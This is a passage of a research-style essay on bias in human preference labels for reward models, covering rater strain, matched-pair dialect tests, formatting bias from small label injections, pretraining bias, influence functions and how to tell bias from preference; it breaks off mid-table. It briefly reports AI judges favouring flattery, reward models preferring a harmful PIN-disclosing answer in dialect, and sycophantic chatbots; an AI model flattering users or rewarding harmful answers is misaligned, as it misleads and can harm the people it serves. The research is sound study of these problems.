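Here p₀ is the probability that an unstrained rater prefers a particular answer, f is the share of labels made under strain, and δ(x) is how far strain shifts that probability for a prompt x. The shift can be large for a prompt about grief and zero for one about geography. A 15-point shift in 20% of the labels produces the 3-point lean described earlier.

The authors predict that strained raters will favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support and are slow to give advice. This is plausible but speculative. Repeat ratings could easily miss this bias, because a rater who is under the same strain both times may give the same biased rating twice. Comparing raters with each other wouldn't help much either if they all share a vendor and a workload.

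There is still no data on this, and the evidence that the work is distressing comes mainly from content moderation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose auditing finished models for the predicted style. The audit would use 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety questions, and collect at least five answers to each prompt. One of its measures is (V + 1)/(R + 1), where V is the number of statements that validate the user's feelings and R is the number that redirect the user to advice or other help. An answer with five validating statements and one redirecting statement would score 3.

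They would first try the measures on three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model. This pilot could show whether preference training made the model more validating, but not whether strained raters caused the change. Strained raters almost certainly weren't the direct cause in this case, because another AI model, GPT-4o, judged the new comparisons used in that training. They present the pilot only as a test of their measures.

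Their most direct prediction is that raters will favour validating answers more as they see more distressing material. Testing it requires either records that only the companies have or an experiment. A company could randomly assign raters to judge the same set of comparisons either before or after a distressing batch of work. It would need roughly 170 labels in each group to detect a shift from 50% to 65% in how often raters choose the validating answer, assuming independent labels and the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect. To detect the resulting 3-point lean by comparing a mixed dataset with an unstrained one, it would need about 4,300 labels in each. The experiment wouldn't expose raters to additional distressing material if the company only changed the order of batches already assigned to them.

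## Finding bias in the labels instead of in the rater

Researchers who study discrimination in hiring usually send employers pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and count how many interviews each name gets, rather than giving the employers an attitude test. *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method, the matched-guise test, which linguists have used since 1960. People hear the same passage in two accents and answer questions about the speakers. Because the words are the same, any difference in the answers must come from the accents.

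A company can do the same with preference labels, by measuring how much a dialect changes its raters' choices.

### A matched-pair test, step by step

To test for a dialect bias, a company would:

1. Write two versions of each of several hundred answers, one in standard English and one in the dialect, with the same content.
2. Show raters both versions in random order, so that a habit of choosing the left-hand answer helps each version equally.
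3. Count how often raters choose the standard version, and compare that share with 50%.

Suppose the company prepares 400 such pairs, shows each to three raters, and finds that 660 of the 1,200 labels (55%) favour standard English. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 1,200), or 2.8 points, so the true share is probably between 52.2% and 57.8%. In Bradley-Terry scores, a 55% share is the same 0.2-point lean as in the earlier examples, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.31.

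Smaller shifts need many more labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift away from 50%, the company needs about:

Labels = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / shift²

For a 2-point shift, this gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0004 = 4,900 labels.

Raters who see the same answer twice, once in dialect, may guess the purpose of the test and correct for their bias. The company could avoid this by having half the raters compare the standard version with a third answer, and the other half compare the dialect version with that same third answer. This is closer to ordinary rating, but it takes four times as many labels because both groups' results contain sampling error.

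| Shift to detect | Labels, versions side by side | Labels, each version against a third answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 200 | 800 |
| 5 points | 780 | 3,100 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 19,600 |
| 1 point | 19,600 | 78,000 |

These figures assume independent labels. If each rater contributes 50 labels, and raters' leans vary as much as in the earlier screening example, the figure of 4,900 labels rises to about 7,300.

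Raters who choose at random dilute the result but don't inflate it, as they would inflate Ghai and colleagues' bias score for individual workers.

Nobody can tell from a 55% share whether the raters noticed the dialect, meant to penalise it, or were wrong to care about it.

### Changing one thing at a time

The difficult step is writing two versions that differ only in the chosen feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite each answer to add the feature. A rewrite can also change the tone or fix a clumsy sentence, so they had the model rewrite the new version to remove the feature. They then compared the two rewrites, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

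Even this doesn't guarantee that the answers differ only in length. One sample answer says in a single sentence that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version also mentions cortisol and advises people to jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day. A rater may prefer it for the added advice rather than for its length.

Dialect is even harder. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, each with a better and a worse answer. They used software to translate the prompts and answers into African American English, following ten grammatical rules and ten rules for spelling words as they sound. In earlier checks, linguistics students who speak the dialect rated the sound-based rewriting 4.69 out of 5 for preserving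 meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

All 17 reward models scored the standard English version higher on average, by a moderate to large margin (Cohen's d from 0.44 to 1.03). But the result almost disappeared when Mire's team used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets. On those pairs, six models favoured standard English, nine favoured African American English, and two showed no clear preference.

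Mire and colleagues suggest that the tweets were too unlike ordinary training data, partly because they had no prompts. Another possible explanation is that reward models score rewritten text lower, whatever the dialect. They would then penalise African American English in the software's pairs, where it was the rewritten version, and favour it in most of the human pairs, where the standard English was the rewritten version. Translating the software's versions back into standard English, as Bharadwaj's team did with their rewrites, would test this.

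Mire's team also tested whether the reward models still scored the better answer higher when the prompt and both answers were in African American English. Average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74%, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. For example, when a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, one reward model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that supplied "1234". When the same exchange was translated into African American English, it scored "1234" higher. So a reward model can be less accurate for speakers of a dialect even if it doesn't penalise the dialect itself.

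When the prompt was in African American English, the models scored answers in standard English higher than answers in the user's dialect. Training on those scores would steer conversations towards standard English. But this result depends on the same software translations, so the same doubts apply.

### Do reward models exaggerate what people prefer?

Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same matched pairs, 100 for each feature, to people and to four reward models, and took the majority view of three people. The reward models' preferences differed from that majority on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon. On average, adding a feature made people slightly less likely to choose an answer (correlation −0.12) but reward models more likely to score it higher (+0.36).

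The reward models usually scored lists higher than prose, but this was not a distortion, because people chose the lists about as often. The reward models did not particularly favor flattery, but a separate group of AI judges, including GPT-4o, chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The 39.4% figure is hard to interpret as a measure of bias. When two versions are about equally good, the majority view of three people is partly chance, so even an unbiased reward model would often disagree with it. The human results are also imprecise. With 100 pairs per feature, the study could reliably detect only shifts of about 14 points or more.

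Comparing how often people and reward models favour a feature is misleading too. Suppose raters choose the standard English version of an answer 55% of the time, and a reward model learns exactly that preference, a score gap of 0.2, with no other error. It will score the standard version higher in every pair. A researcher who counts wins will report 55% for people and 100% for the model, although the model's preference is no stronger than the raters'. A fairer method would convert the model's score gaps into probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula and compare those with the raters' choices.

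This problem affects most of the win rates in this research, but it can't explain why people and models have opposite preferences. So the evidence that reward models overvalue jargon and vagueness is stronger than the evidence that they exaggerate preferences people do have.

### How few labels it takes

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, showed that a small amount of data can teach a reward model a bias. They began with about 71,600 pairs of answers and deleted those containing bold text or lists. Then they added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer used bold text or a list and the rejected one was the same answer without that formatting. They tested each trained reward model on 200 matched pairs per format.

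| Biased pairs added | Bold version scores higher | List version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500) | 88.0% | 77.5% |

About 100 pairs were enough to clearly bias the reward model towards lists. The language models that Zhang's team trained with these reward models then used more bold text and lists than before.

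However, these conditions were unusually favourable to the bias. All the added pairs pointed the same way, and the team had removed the examples that might have contradicted them. In an ordinary dataset, thousands of other labels could offset a few hundred from biased raters. The original labels also came from GPT-4 rather than people, so the experiment only shows how reward models learn. It is most relevant to human raters when a feature is rare. If only 100 pairs in a dataset differ in dialect, the few raters who happened to judge them could largely determine what the reward model learns about dialect.

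Zhang and colleagues also looked at human choices. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare AI answers, 7.6% of preferred answers contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of rejected ones. In a different dataset, where GPT-4 was the judge, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. Companies that replace human raters with an AI judge to avoid bias may be introducing a stronger bias.

### Bias that didn't come from the raters

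A reward model usually starts as a language model trained on large amounts of text. It can learn biases from that text, known as pretraining bias, before it is trained on any preference labels. A company that finds a dialect bias in its reward model may therefore be wrong to blame the raters.

To separate the influence of the starting model from that of the labels, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on the same labels with identical settings. Each reward model then scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama versions gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. The raters can't have caused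 this difference, because the labels were the same.

More labels reduced the gap, but in these experiments it took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring the Llama and Gemma versions close together. Even that many didn't close the gap between either of them and a third starting model, Qwen. One-word answers are an artificial test, and nobody knows how well their scores predict the scores of full answers. The comparison can also find only biases that differ between starting models. If web text gave Llama and Gemma the same prejudice against a dialect, their reward models would share it and the comparison would miss it.

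Barnhart and colleagues tested for such a prejudice directly, in language models rather than reward models. They inserted tweets in African American English or standard English into sentences such as "He says '…'. He is", and recorded how likely the model was to continue with "brilliant", "lazy" or another trait. For each trait, they calculated an association score:

Score = average of log(probability after African American English / probability after standard English)

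A positive score means the model links the trait more with African American English. The researchers call such links covert bias because the sentences never mention race. Llama 3 8B linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with standard English.

The team then trained the model on Anthropic's human preference data with three methods. None changed the overall pattern much, and some scores moved further from zero. After training with one method, DPO, which uses the labels directly without a reward model, trait scores rose by an average of 0.175, a 19% increase in the ratio of the two probabilities. The rise was similar for most traits, so the overall pattern changed little.

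Barnhart's team also had GPT-3.5 translate about 75,000 of the preference examples into African American English and trained on the translations instead, but the bias remained. They concluded that preference training does not adequately reduce covert bias and sometimes amplifies it.

This is good evidence that much of the bias existed before any rater's choices could affect it. It is weaker evidence that preference training can't remove the bias, because the labels recorded which answers were helpful or harmless, not which ones treated dialects equally. The researchers also trained only a small set of added parameters and suggest that training all the parameters might have changed more.

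Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the preference datasets they examined, so raters had few chances to penalise it directly. This is another reason to doubt that raters are the main source of dialect bias in reward models. But raters could still cause the bias indirectly. If they mark down slang and informal writing, for example, a reward model might extend that penalty to a dialect it treats as informal.

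A company could estimate how much each source contributes with three matched-pair tests. Here is an invented example for dialect:

| Tested on the same pairs | Gap in favour of standard English | Equivalent share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 0.2 | 55% |
| Reward model trained on all labels | 0.6 | 65% |
| Reward model trained without pairs that differ in dialect | 0.4 | 60% |

In this example, a gap of 0.4 remains even when the reward model has learned nothing directly from raters' reactions to dialect. That gap must come from pretraining or from related features such as informality. The labels on dialect pairs add another 0.2, which matches the raters' own bias. Retraining or replacing the raters would therefore remove at most a third of the total gap, unless it also changed how they judged informal writing.

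None of these studies ran all three tests on dialect, but Zhang's team ran the last one on formatting. Their reward model still scored bold text higher in 57.5% of pairs after they had deleted every example of it. With only 200 pairs, that is barely distinguishable from 50%.

### Finding features nobody thought to test

A matched-pair test can only find a bias that someone suspects. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that searches for candidates in the labels a company already has:

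1. Software turns each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to describe each difference using about four of 32 features.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong, and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model checks the description on 300 other pairs.
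3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

The team applied this to seven preference datasets. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 points, often because visitors preferred a toxic reply. In Anthropic's data, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered it by 14 points. PRISM's raters disliked an informal tone, while Reddit users liked it. The features captured about two-thirds of what a trained reward model could predict about people's choices.

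An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), compresses preference data into written principles that people can inspect for bias. Movva's team found at least 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences with their method, including the dislike of refusals, which the earlier method missed.

These features are correlations, and some are misleading. In a dataset called Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability wasn't relevant to most of the questions. The lower win rate therefore doesn't show that the raters didn't care about the environment, and 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

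The researchers also compared the features with 5,000 explanations raters had written for their choices. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature present in the pair, against 33% for features chosen at random. This suggests that the descriptions make sense to people, but it doesn't show that the features caused the choices. In Wu's choice-blindness experiment, raters wrote plausible reasons for choices they had never made.

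If a dataset identifies its raters, the method can also estimate each rater's preferences. Most raters in the Community Alignment dataset preferred bulleted lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A company could learn this from labels it already has, without giving raters a questionnaire or an IAT.

The method works only if the answers in a dataset differ in the trait that the suspected bias concerns. If every answer is in standard English, no analysis of the labels will reveal a dialect bias, and the company will have to write matched pairs instead.

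Other researchers automate both the guessing and the testing. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a system that proposed explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, then tested them with altered versions of the answers. It identified six possible biases, all more specific than "length" or "confidence". In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), software proposes possible biases, writes the matched versions, and checks whether an AI's written reasoning mentions the feature that changed its decision. Both systems were designed for AI models. A company could use either one to choose which features to test on raters, but it would still have to pay for the labels.

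### Tracing a bias to particular labels

Once a company knows that its reward model has a bias, it may want to know which labels taught it. Retraining the model without each label in turn would be far too slow. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

Influence of a label = −(slope of the test error) × H⁻¹ × (slope of that label's penalty)

The company first collects a small set of labels it trusts. The test error is the reward model's total penalty on that set, and each slope is how fast a penalty changes as the model's parameters change. H measures how sharply the training penalty curves, which determines how far the parameters would shift if one label counted slightly more. A positive influence means giving the label more weight would make the model worse on the trusted set.

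Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested this by planting biased labels. They flipped 6.56% of 15,000 labels from Anthropic's helpfulness data to favour the longer answer. In a separate test, they flipped 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic answer. Then they checked whether the flipped labels had higher influence scores than the rest.

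The method scored a planted length label higher than a randomly chosen untouched label 80% of the time, and a planted sycophancy label higher 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also beat GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked to judge which answer was more helpful. The method worked with about 50 trusted labels.

That is less useful than it sounds, because planted labels were rare. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of the 984 planted length labels would mean flagging about 5,900 labels, of which only 13% would be planted. A company could reasonably send the flagged labels for a second opinion, but it shouldn't simply delete them or discipline the raters who gave them.

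The method also depends heavily on the choice of trusted labels. The 80% result came from a trusted set where the better answer was always short. When Min and colleagues used a set where the better answer was long, the figure fell to 20%, so the method mostly ranked the biased labels as the good ones. The company has to know which bias it is looking for and decide in advance what unbiased labels look like.

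Real biases are also harder to tie to particular labels than planted ones. Min's team knew which labels they had flipped. But if raters choose the standard English version of equally good answers 55 times out of 100 instead of 50, they make five extra choices, and no fact determines which five are extra. A company can measure that bias across the whole set of labels without being able to identify any single label as wrong.

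## Telling a bias from a preference

A matched-pair test might show that raters choose the standard English version of an answer 55% of the time. Calling the extra five points a bias assumes that dialect shouldn't affect the choice. Most people would accept that assumption, but it is less obvious that length shouldn't matter, because longer answers are sometimes better. The labels can look the same whether raters are rewarding useful detail or padding.

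### Why more labels don't settle it

Suppose a rater's score for an answer has two parts:

Score = value + b × z

Here value is what the answer is really worth, z is a feature such as length in hundreds of words, and b is how far each unit of that feature distorts the score. For any number c, the same score also equals:

(value + c × z) + (b − c) × z

This moves part of the effect of length out of the bias and into the value. Say raters compare a 100-word answer about mortgages with a 300-word one and choose the long one 65% of the time, a score gap of 0.6. All four explanations in this table fit:

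| Explanation | Value of short answer | Value of long answer | b | Score of short answer | Score of long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The extra words are padding | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.30 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Half the effect is bias | 2.15 | 2.45 | 0.15 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Raters value length correctly | 2.30 | 2.90 | 0 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Raters undervalue length | 2.50 | 3.50 | −0.20 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

The long answer should win only 50% of the time if the extra words are padding, but 73% of the time if raters undervalue length. The company would have to correct its reward model in opposite directions in these two cases, and a million more labels would only confirm the 65% win rate, not show which correction is right.

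Better data solves other identifiability problems. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) lists conditions under which comparisons reveal the score gap. One is that the people who judge one kind of answer don't differ in relevant ways from those who judge another. This can fail when raters write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, may ask specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. Assigning prompts at random solves that problem and makes the 65% trustworthy, but it doesn't show how much of the 65% reflects value and how much reflects bias.

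A different kind of label doesn't necessarily help either. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) deals with a reward model that estimates both an answer's quality and the spread of opinion about it. Doubling both estimates leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so comparisons can't determine their scale. The paper proposes collecting labels on whether each answer passes two fixed quality thresholds. But a rater who scores long answers too high will also let too many of them pass.

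### Any motive can fit any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

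Such a planner is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the usual scientific preference for simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, because three of the simplest explanations are also absurd. In one, the rater wants nothing and happens to produce these labels. In another, the rater wants exactly the labels they give. In the third, the rater wants the opposite of every label and fails every time. None of these takes much longer to write down than the behaviour itself. Reversing both the rater's wants and the planner in any sensible explanation also produces another explanation of the same labels that is about as long.

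They argue that a sensible explanation is probably longer, because it must say how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that a sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture, and the rest of the argument depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language for measuring length.

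Even given this result, some explanations are more believable than others. Nobody thinks that raters want bad answers and keep choosing good ones by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann say people agree about this because they share "normative assumptions" about what humans want and how they go wrong, which they can't have learned from behaviour alone. These assumptions rule out the absurd explanations of the mortgage labels, but not any of the four in the table.

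*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the result, compares it to having two physical theories that make identical predictions. A physicist could use either theory, but a company's choice of explanation matters because it determines what the company trains its model to do.

### What extra assumptions can buy

Economists face the same difficulty when they use people's purchases to infer what makes those people better off. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, argue that choices alone can never reveal this, even with unlimited data and perfectly rational people, but that choices combined with one reasonable assumption can reveal a lot.

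Their example is a person betting on coin flips. After three heads, the person turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and takes one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. After three tails, they do the reverse. If we assume that they value money equally whichever side comes up, they must believe that the other side is "due", which is a mistake. Now suppose that after three heads they choose a bet that pays four oranges on tails over one that pays five apples on tails and also pays more fruit on heads. We inferred from the money bets that they expect tails after three heads, so they probably like oranges more than apples.

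A company could use arithmetic questions to estimate how much of raters' preference for longer answers is bias. Suppose that when two arithmetic answers are both correct, raters choose the longer one 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.41. On questions asking for advice, they choose the longer answer 70% of the time, a log-odds of 0.85. If the extra words in the arithmetic answers are worthless, and raters are equally biased on both kinds of question, the difference of 0.44 is what length is worth in advice. Without the bias, raters would choose the longer advice about 61% of the time.

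Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether software could learn such biases by itself. They simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence moving around a small grid. The software either trained on tasks for which it was given the agents' goals, or started from the assumption that the agents were close to optimal. Learning the biases helped somewhat, but the errors of the neural network used to learn them outweighed the gain. Newer networks might do better, though they would still need either known goals or the assumption that the agents are close to optimal.

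Another reply, based on an idea called resource rationality, assumes that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that this assumption could narrow down which errors are plausible. A rater in a hurry might use length as a quick sign of thoroughness, which is much more plausible than a rater wanting bad answers. The approach would give more weight to choices made after longer thought. But Armstrong and Mindermann had already warned that applying the idea in practice looks extremely difficult, and a rater can still hold a prejudice after thinking for a long time.

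Response times are of limited use for telling a bias from a preference, because a rater who quickly rejects an answer in dialect may have either a strong reason or a strong prejudice. *Time Will Tell* (2018) shows that response times can reveal preferences without assumptions about the random noise in people's choices, and *ResponseRank* (2025) uses them to estimate how strongly raters prefer an answer. Neither paper deals with systematic bias.

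Disagreement between raters can also help distinguish a bias from a preference. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, software can recover the factors that all raters share. If one rater responds to accuracy, clarity and length, and another to accuracy, clarity and flattery, the shared factors are accuracy and clarity. To treat these as the true values, Ng and colleagues must assume that every rater cares about everything that matters and that no bias affects them all. They acknowledge that a bias shared by everyone would look like a real value. This is a serious limitation because averaging the ratings doesn't remove a shared bias either. Their other method starts with a feature the company has already declared irrelevant, such as length, so it can't show whether that feature is irrelevant.

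Some choices reflect what a rater believes about the model, rather than the rater's values or a bias. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to choose between videos of faster and more cautious driving, to help train a self-driving car. People who had first watched the car crash chose caution more often than people who had first watched it drive well. The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no introductory video, and the analysis included only answers given with extreme confidence. Still, a rater who believes that a model invents facts in long answers could prefer short ones without disliking length.

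*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a theoretical study of how to infer people's goals from their behaviour, concludes that nobody can realistically remove all ambiguity about those goals, except perhaps in very narrow domains. A company therefore needs a standard from outside the labels to tell a bias from a preference.

### Four possible standards

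The simplest standard is a stated rule. If a company declares that a person's name must not affect how raters judge an answer, any effect of the name is bias. Experiments with matched CVs are so persuasive because nearly everyone accepts this rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would go further and train AI systems to follow norms that suit their role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of people's preferences. They want everyone affected to help negotiate those norms. But few features have an agreed rule, and negotiators may disagree about warmth or length as much as raters do.

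A company could also ask raters whether they stand by their choices. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) tested this with lotteries. Participants first said which rules they wanted their choices to follow, such as choosing A over C if they chose A over B and B over C. They accepted such rules about 85% of the time, but accepted deliberately silly versions only about 10% of the time, so they weren't just agreeing with everything. When their later choices broke a rule they had accepted, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the conflict. Participants changed their choices in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the contradiction in place in just over a third.

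So reflection can identify many mistakes, but not all of them. Some raters would defend their prejudices however long they reflected. Raters' answers may also depend on when the company asks. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment in which heroin addicts put a price on a future dose of a substitute drug. Those who had just had a dose offered less than those who were craving one, although both groups were choosing for the same future situation.

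It is risky to count every contradiction as a mistake, such as when people choose one option but put a higher value on the other, because noise can produce contradictions even when preferences are stable. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) shows that, even under its strongest assumptions about noise, half of all possible combinations of choices and valuations are compatible with stable preferences. Noise could explain the results of most of the experiments it re-examines.

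Experts can catch false statements that ordinary raters miss, so their verdicts are a good standard for accuracy, but a worse one for style. A doctor may prefer an answer full of medical terms that a patient can't follow. If a company treats doctors' labels as the truth, it will count patients' preference for plain language as an error.

The last standard is what happens to users afterwards. A company could randomly give people the short or the long mortgage answer and check a week later who understood the terms of their loan. Unlike the other standards, which don't quite manage this, it measures the value of an answer separately from what raters think of it. But it is slow, and someone still has to choose which outcome to measure. Continued use is a poor measure because a user might keep returning to a flattering chatbot that makes them worse off, much as Kőszegi and Rabin point out that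 a person might be happier with no candy in the house and yet never choose to get rid of it.

### Five hard cases

Dialect is the easiest case when two answers say the same thing and the user has expressed no preference, because a rule against penalising dialect is widely acceptable. It gets harder if the user writes in African American English, because some users might welcome a reply in the same dialect and others might find it patronising. Raters who don't speak the dialect are poor judges of how users would react, even after careful reflection, so the company should ask people who do speak it.

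*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers among common errors in preference data, but notes that one user may want detail that another finds excessive. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add that the best length depends on the task, since a summary should be more concise than creative writing. A rater who prefers long stories and short summaries may have no bias at all, although averaging across both tasks could make the rater look biased. Outcomes are probably the best standard for telling a bias from a preference, at least for factual questions.

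The effects of a warm reply can conflict. It may make a lonely user feel better tonight but less likely to call a friend tomorrow. A therapist could advise on which effect matters more, but the company would have to decide how much its product should act like a therapist.

Whether agreement with the user is a fault depends on whether the user is right. If a user says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the claim is false, and raters who prefer the agreeing answer have made a mistake. If the user says that a poem is moving, agreement may be sincere. A company that penalises all agreement would teach its model to contradict people who are right.

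Political slant is the hardest case. Conservative and liberal raters may all stand by their labels on reflection, and experts have political views too. A company could require equal treatment, so that a request for a joke about one party gets the same response as a request about its rival. That works for jokes, but not for questions where the parties' records differ. Balancing the pool of raters doesn't produce a neutral answer either, because the midpoint between parties varies by country and over time. The company has to choose a policy and should publish it.

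### When raters answer different questions

Raters can also disagree because they understand the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Psychologists say a question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in every group. A question about helpfulness lacks it here, even if none of the raters are biased.

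Suppose half the raters look for information and half for support. The first half choose an informative answer over a comforting one 88% of the time, and the second half choose it 12% of the time. Together they split 50/50, so the reward model learns that the two answers are equally good, which neither half believes. Showing raters the same pair again wouldn't reveal the problem, since each may be very consistent. When raters interpret the question differently, as they do here, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend fixing the question. If the raters understood it the same way but had different values, training separate models for different users might be better.

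One suggested way to look for bias is differential item functioning, a method from educational testing. If boys do better than girls on a maths question about baseball, they might be better at maths, or they might just know more about baseball. To find out which, analysts compare boys and girls with the same score on the rest of the test. If the boys still do better on this question, it probably measures something besides maths.

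For raters, the procedure might go like this:

1. Have raters from two countries mark many answers as helpful or unhelpful.
2. Group together raters who found about the same share of the other answers helpful, so that general generosity doesn't affect the result.
3. Within each group, compare how raters from the two countries marked one particular answer.

Suppose raters from two countries judge a comforting answer that contains little information. Among raters who found 60% of the other answers helpful, 80% of those from the first country approve of it, compared with 50% of those from the second. The odds of approval are 4 to 1 in the first country and 1 to 1 in the second, a ratio of 4. The analyst calculates this ratio for each group of raters who found a similar share of the other answers helpful, then combines the results. If the combined ratio is well above or below 1, the answer needs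 a closer look.

The method doesn't show why the countries differ. Raters in one country may understand "helpful" differently, or they may understand it the same way but value comfort more. Asking raters separately how informative and how comforting each answer is would help distinguish these explanations. Also, if every question is equally harder for one group, the results look the same as if that group were less able. Because of this identifiability problem, the analyst has to assume that at least some questions work the same way for everyone.

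Ordinary preference labels need an adjustment because raters always pick one answer in each pair, so no rater can be generous overall. The company could instead match raters by how often they choose the better answer when one is clearly better.

### What does zero mean on the IAT?

The IAT has a similar problem. A score of zero means someone sorts equally fast under both pairings. To conclude that the person has no preference, a researcher needs a theory that connects sorting speed to attitudes.

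The analysis of 36 studies that Greenwald's team used to defend the zero point comes from Cvencek, Meltzoff and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analytic Use of Balanced Identity Theory to Validate the Implicit Association Test*. Their theory is that two ideas become more closely linked when both are linked to a third. For example, a woman who associates both herself and women in general with good things should associate herself more strongly with women:

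Self–women link = k × (self–good link) × (women–good link)

Here k is a constant. If she has no preference between women and men, the women–good link is zero, and her self-esteem (the self–good link) should have no effect on how strongly she identifies with women. So the true neutral point is the score at which self-esteem has no such effect.

If the real neutral point is a score of 0.2, a woman who scores zero has a true women–good link of −0.2. With k = 1, raising her self–good link by 0.5 would then lower her self–women link by 0.1. If the real neutral point is zero, the same increase would not change her self–women link. Cvencek and colleagues found that the data supported zero as the neutral point.

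This is decent evidence, but only if the theory is right. Most of the data came from the researchers who developed the theory and from their collaborators and students. The studies also covered many topics, from race and gender to food, so they can't fully resolve the dispute over the zero point for race in particular. A critic could also define neutrality as the score at which people treat both groups equally, which might be a different number.

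Researchers also dispute whether the IAT measures a person's own attitude or their knowledge of the culture. Someone may link old age with bad things because they dislike old people, or because they have heard a lifetime of jokes about ageing. IAT scores match people's own stated attitudes better than their beliefs about what others think, which suggests that personal attitudes matter more, though culture may still have some influence.

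When labeling preferences, a rater may like an answer in dialect but choose the standard English version because they expect most users to prefer it. A company could ask some raters which answer they prefer and others which answer most users would prefer. If only the second group favors standard English, that reflects the raters' beliefs about users. Those beliefs may be accurate, but the company would still have to decide whether to train its model on users' prejudice.

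## Whether training or task design can change how raters judge

A company that considers its raters' preference for standard English a bias could try to train them out of it. According to the third premise of the sceptical argument, the training would need to have a lasting effect, and psychologists haven't found any that does.

### A contest to lower IAT scores

*Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences* (Lai, Marini and colleagues, 2014) reports a contest in which research teams submitted 17 brief interventions meant to reduce the preference for White over Black people on the race IAT. The contest had four rounds and 17,021 participants, and teams could revise their interventions between rounds. Eight of the 17 lowered scores on a test taken immediately afterwards. The most effective was a vivid story in which a White man assaults the reader and a Black man rescues them. Asking people to consider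 egalitarian values or take someone else's perspective generally failed, which is discouraging for any company whose guidelines just ask raters to be fair. The interventions also did little to reduce preferences involving Asian and Hispanic people, so a company might need separate training for each bias.

Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016) then checked whether the effects lasted, in two studies with 6,321 students. They tested the eight successful interventions and a sham intervention that taught people to fake the IAT. Participants retook the test an average of 3.3 days later in the first study and 1.9 days later in the second. The table gives the combined results as Cohen's d, the difference from an untrained control group, measured in standard deviations.

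| What participants did | Fall in IAT score at once | Fall hours or days later |
|---|---|---|
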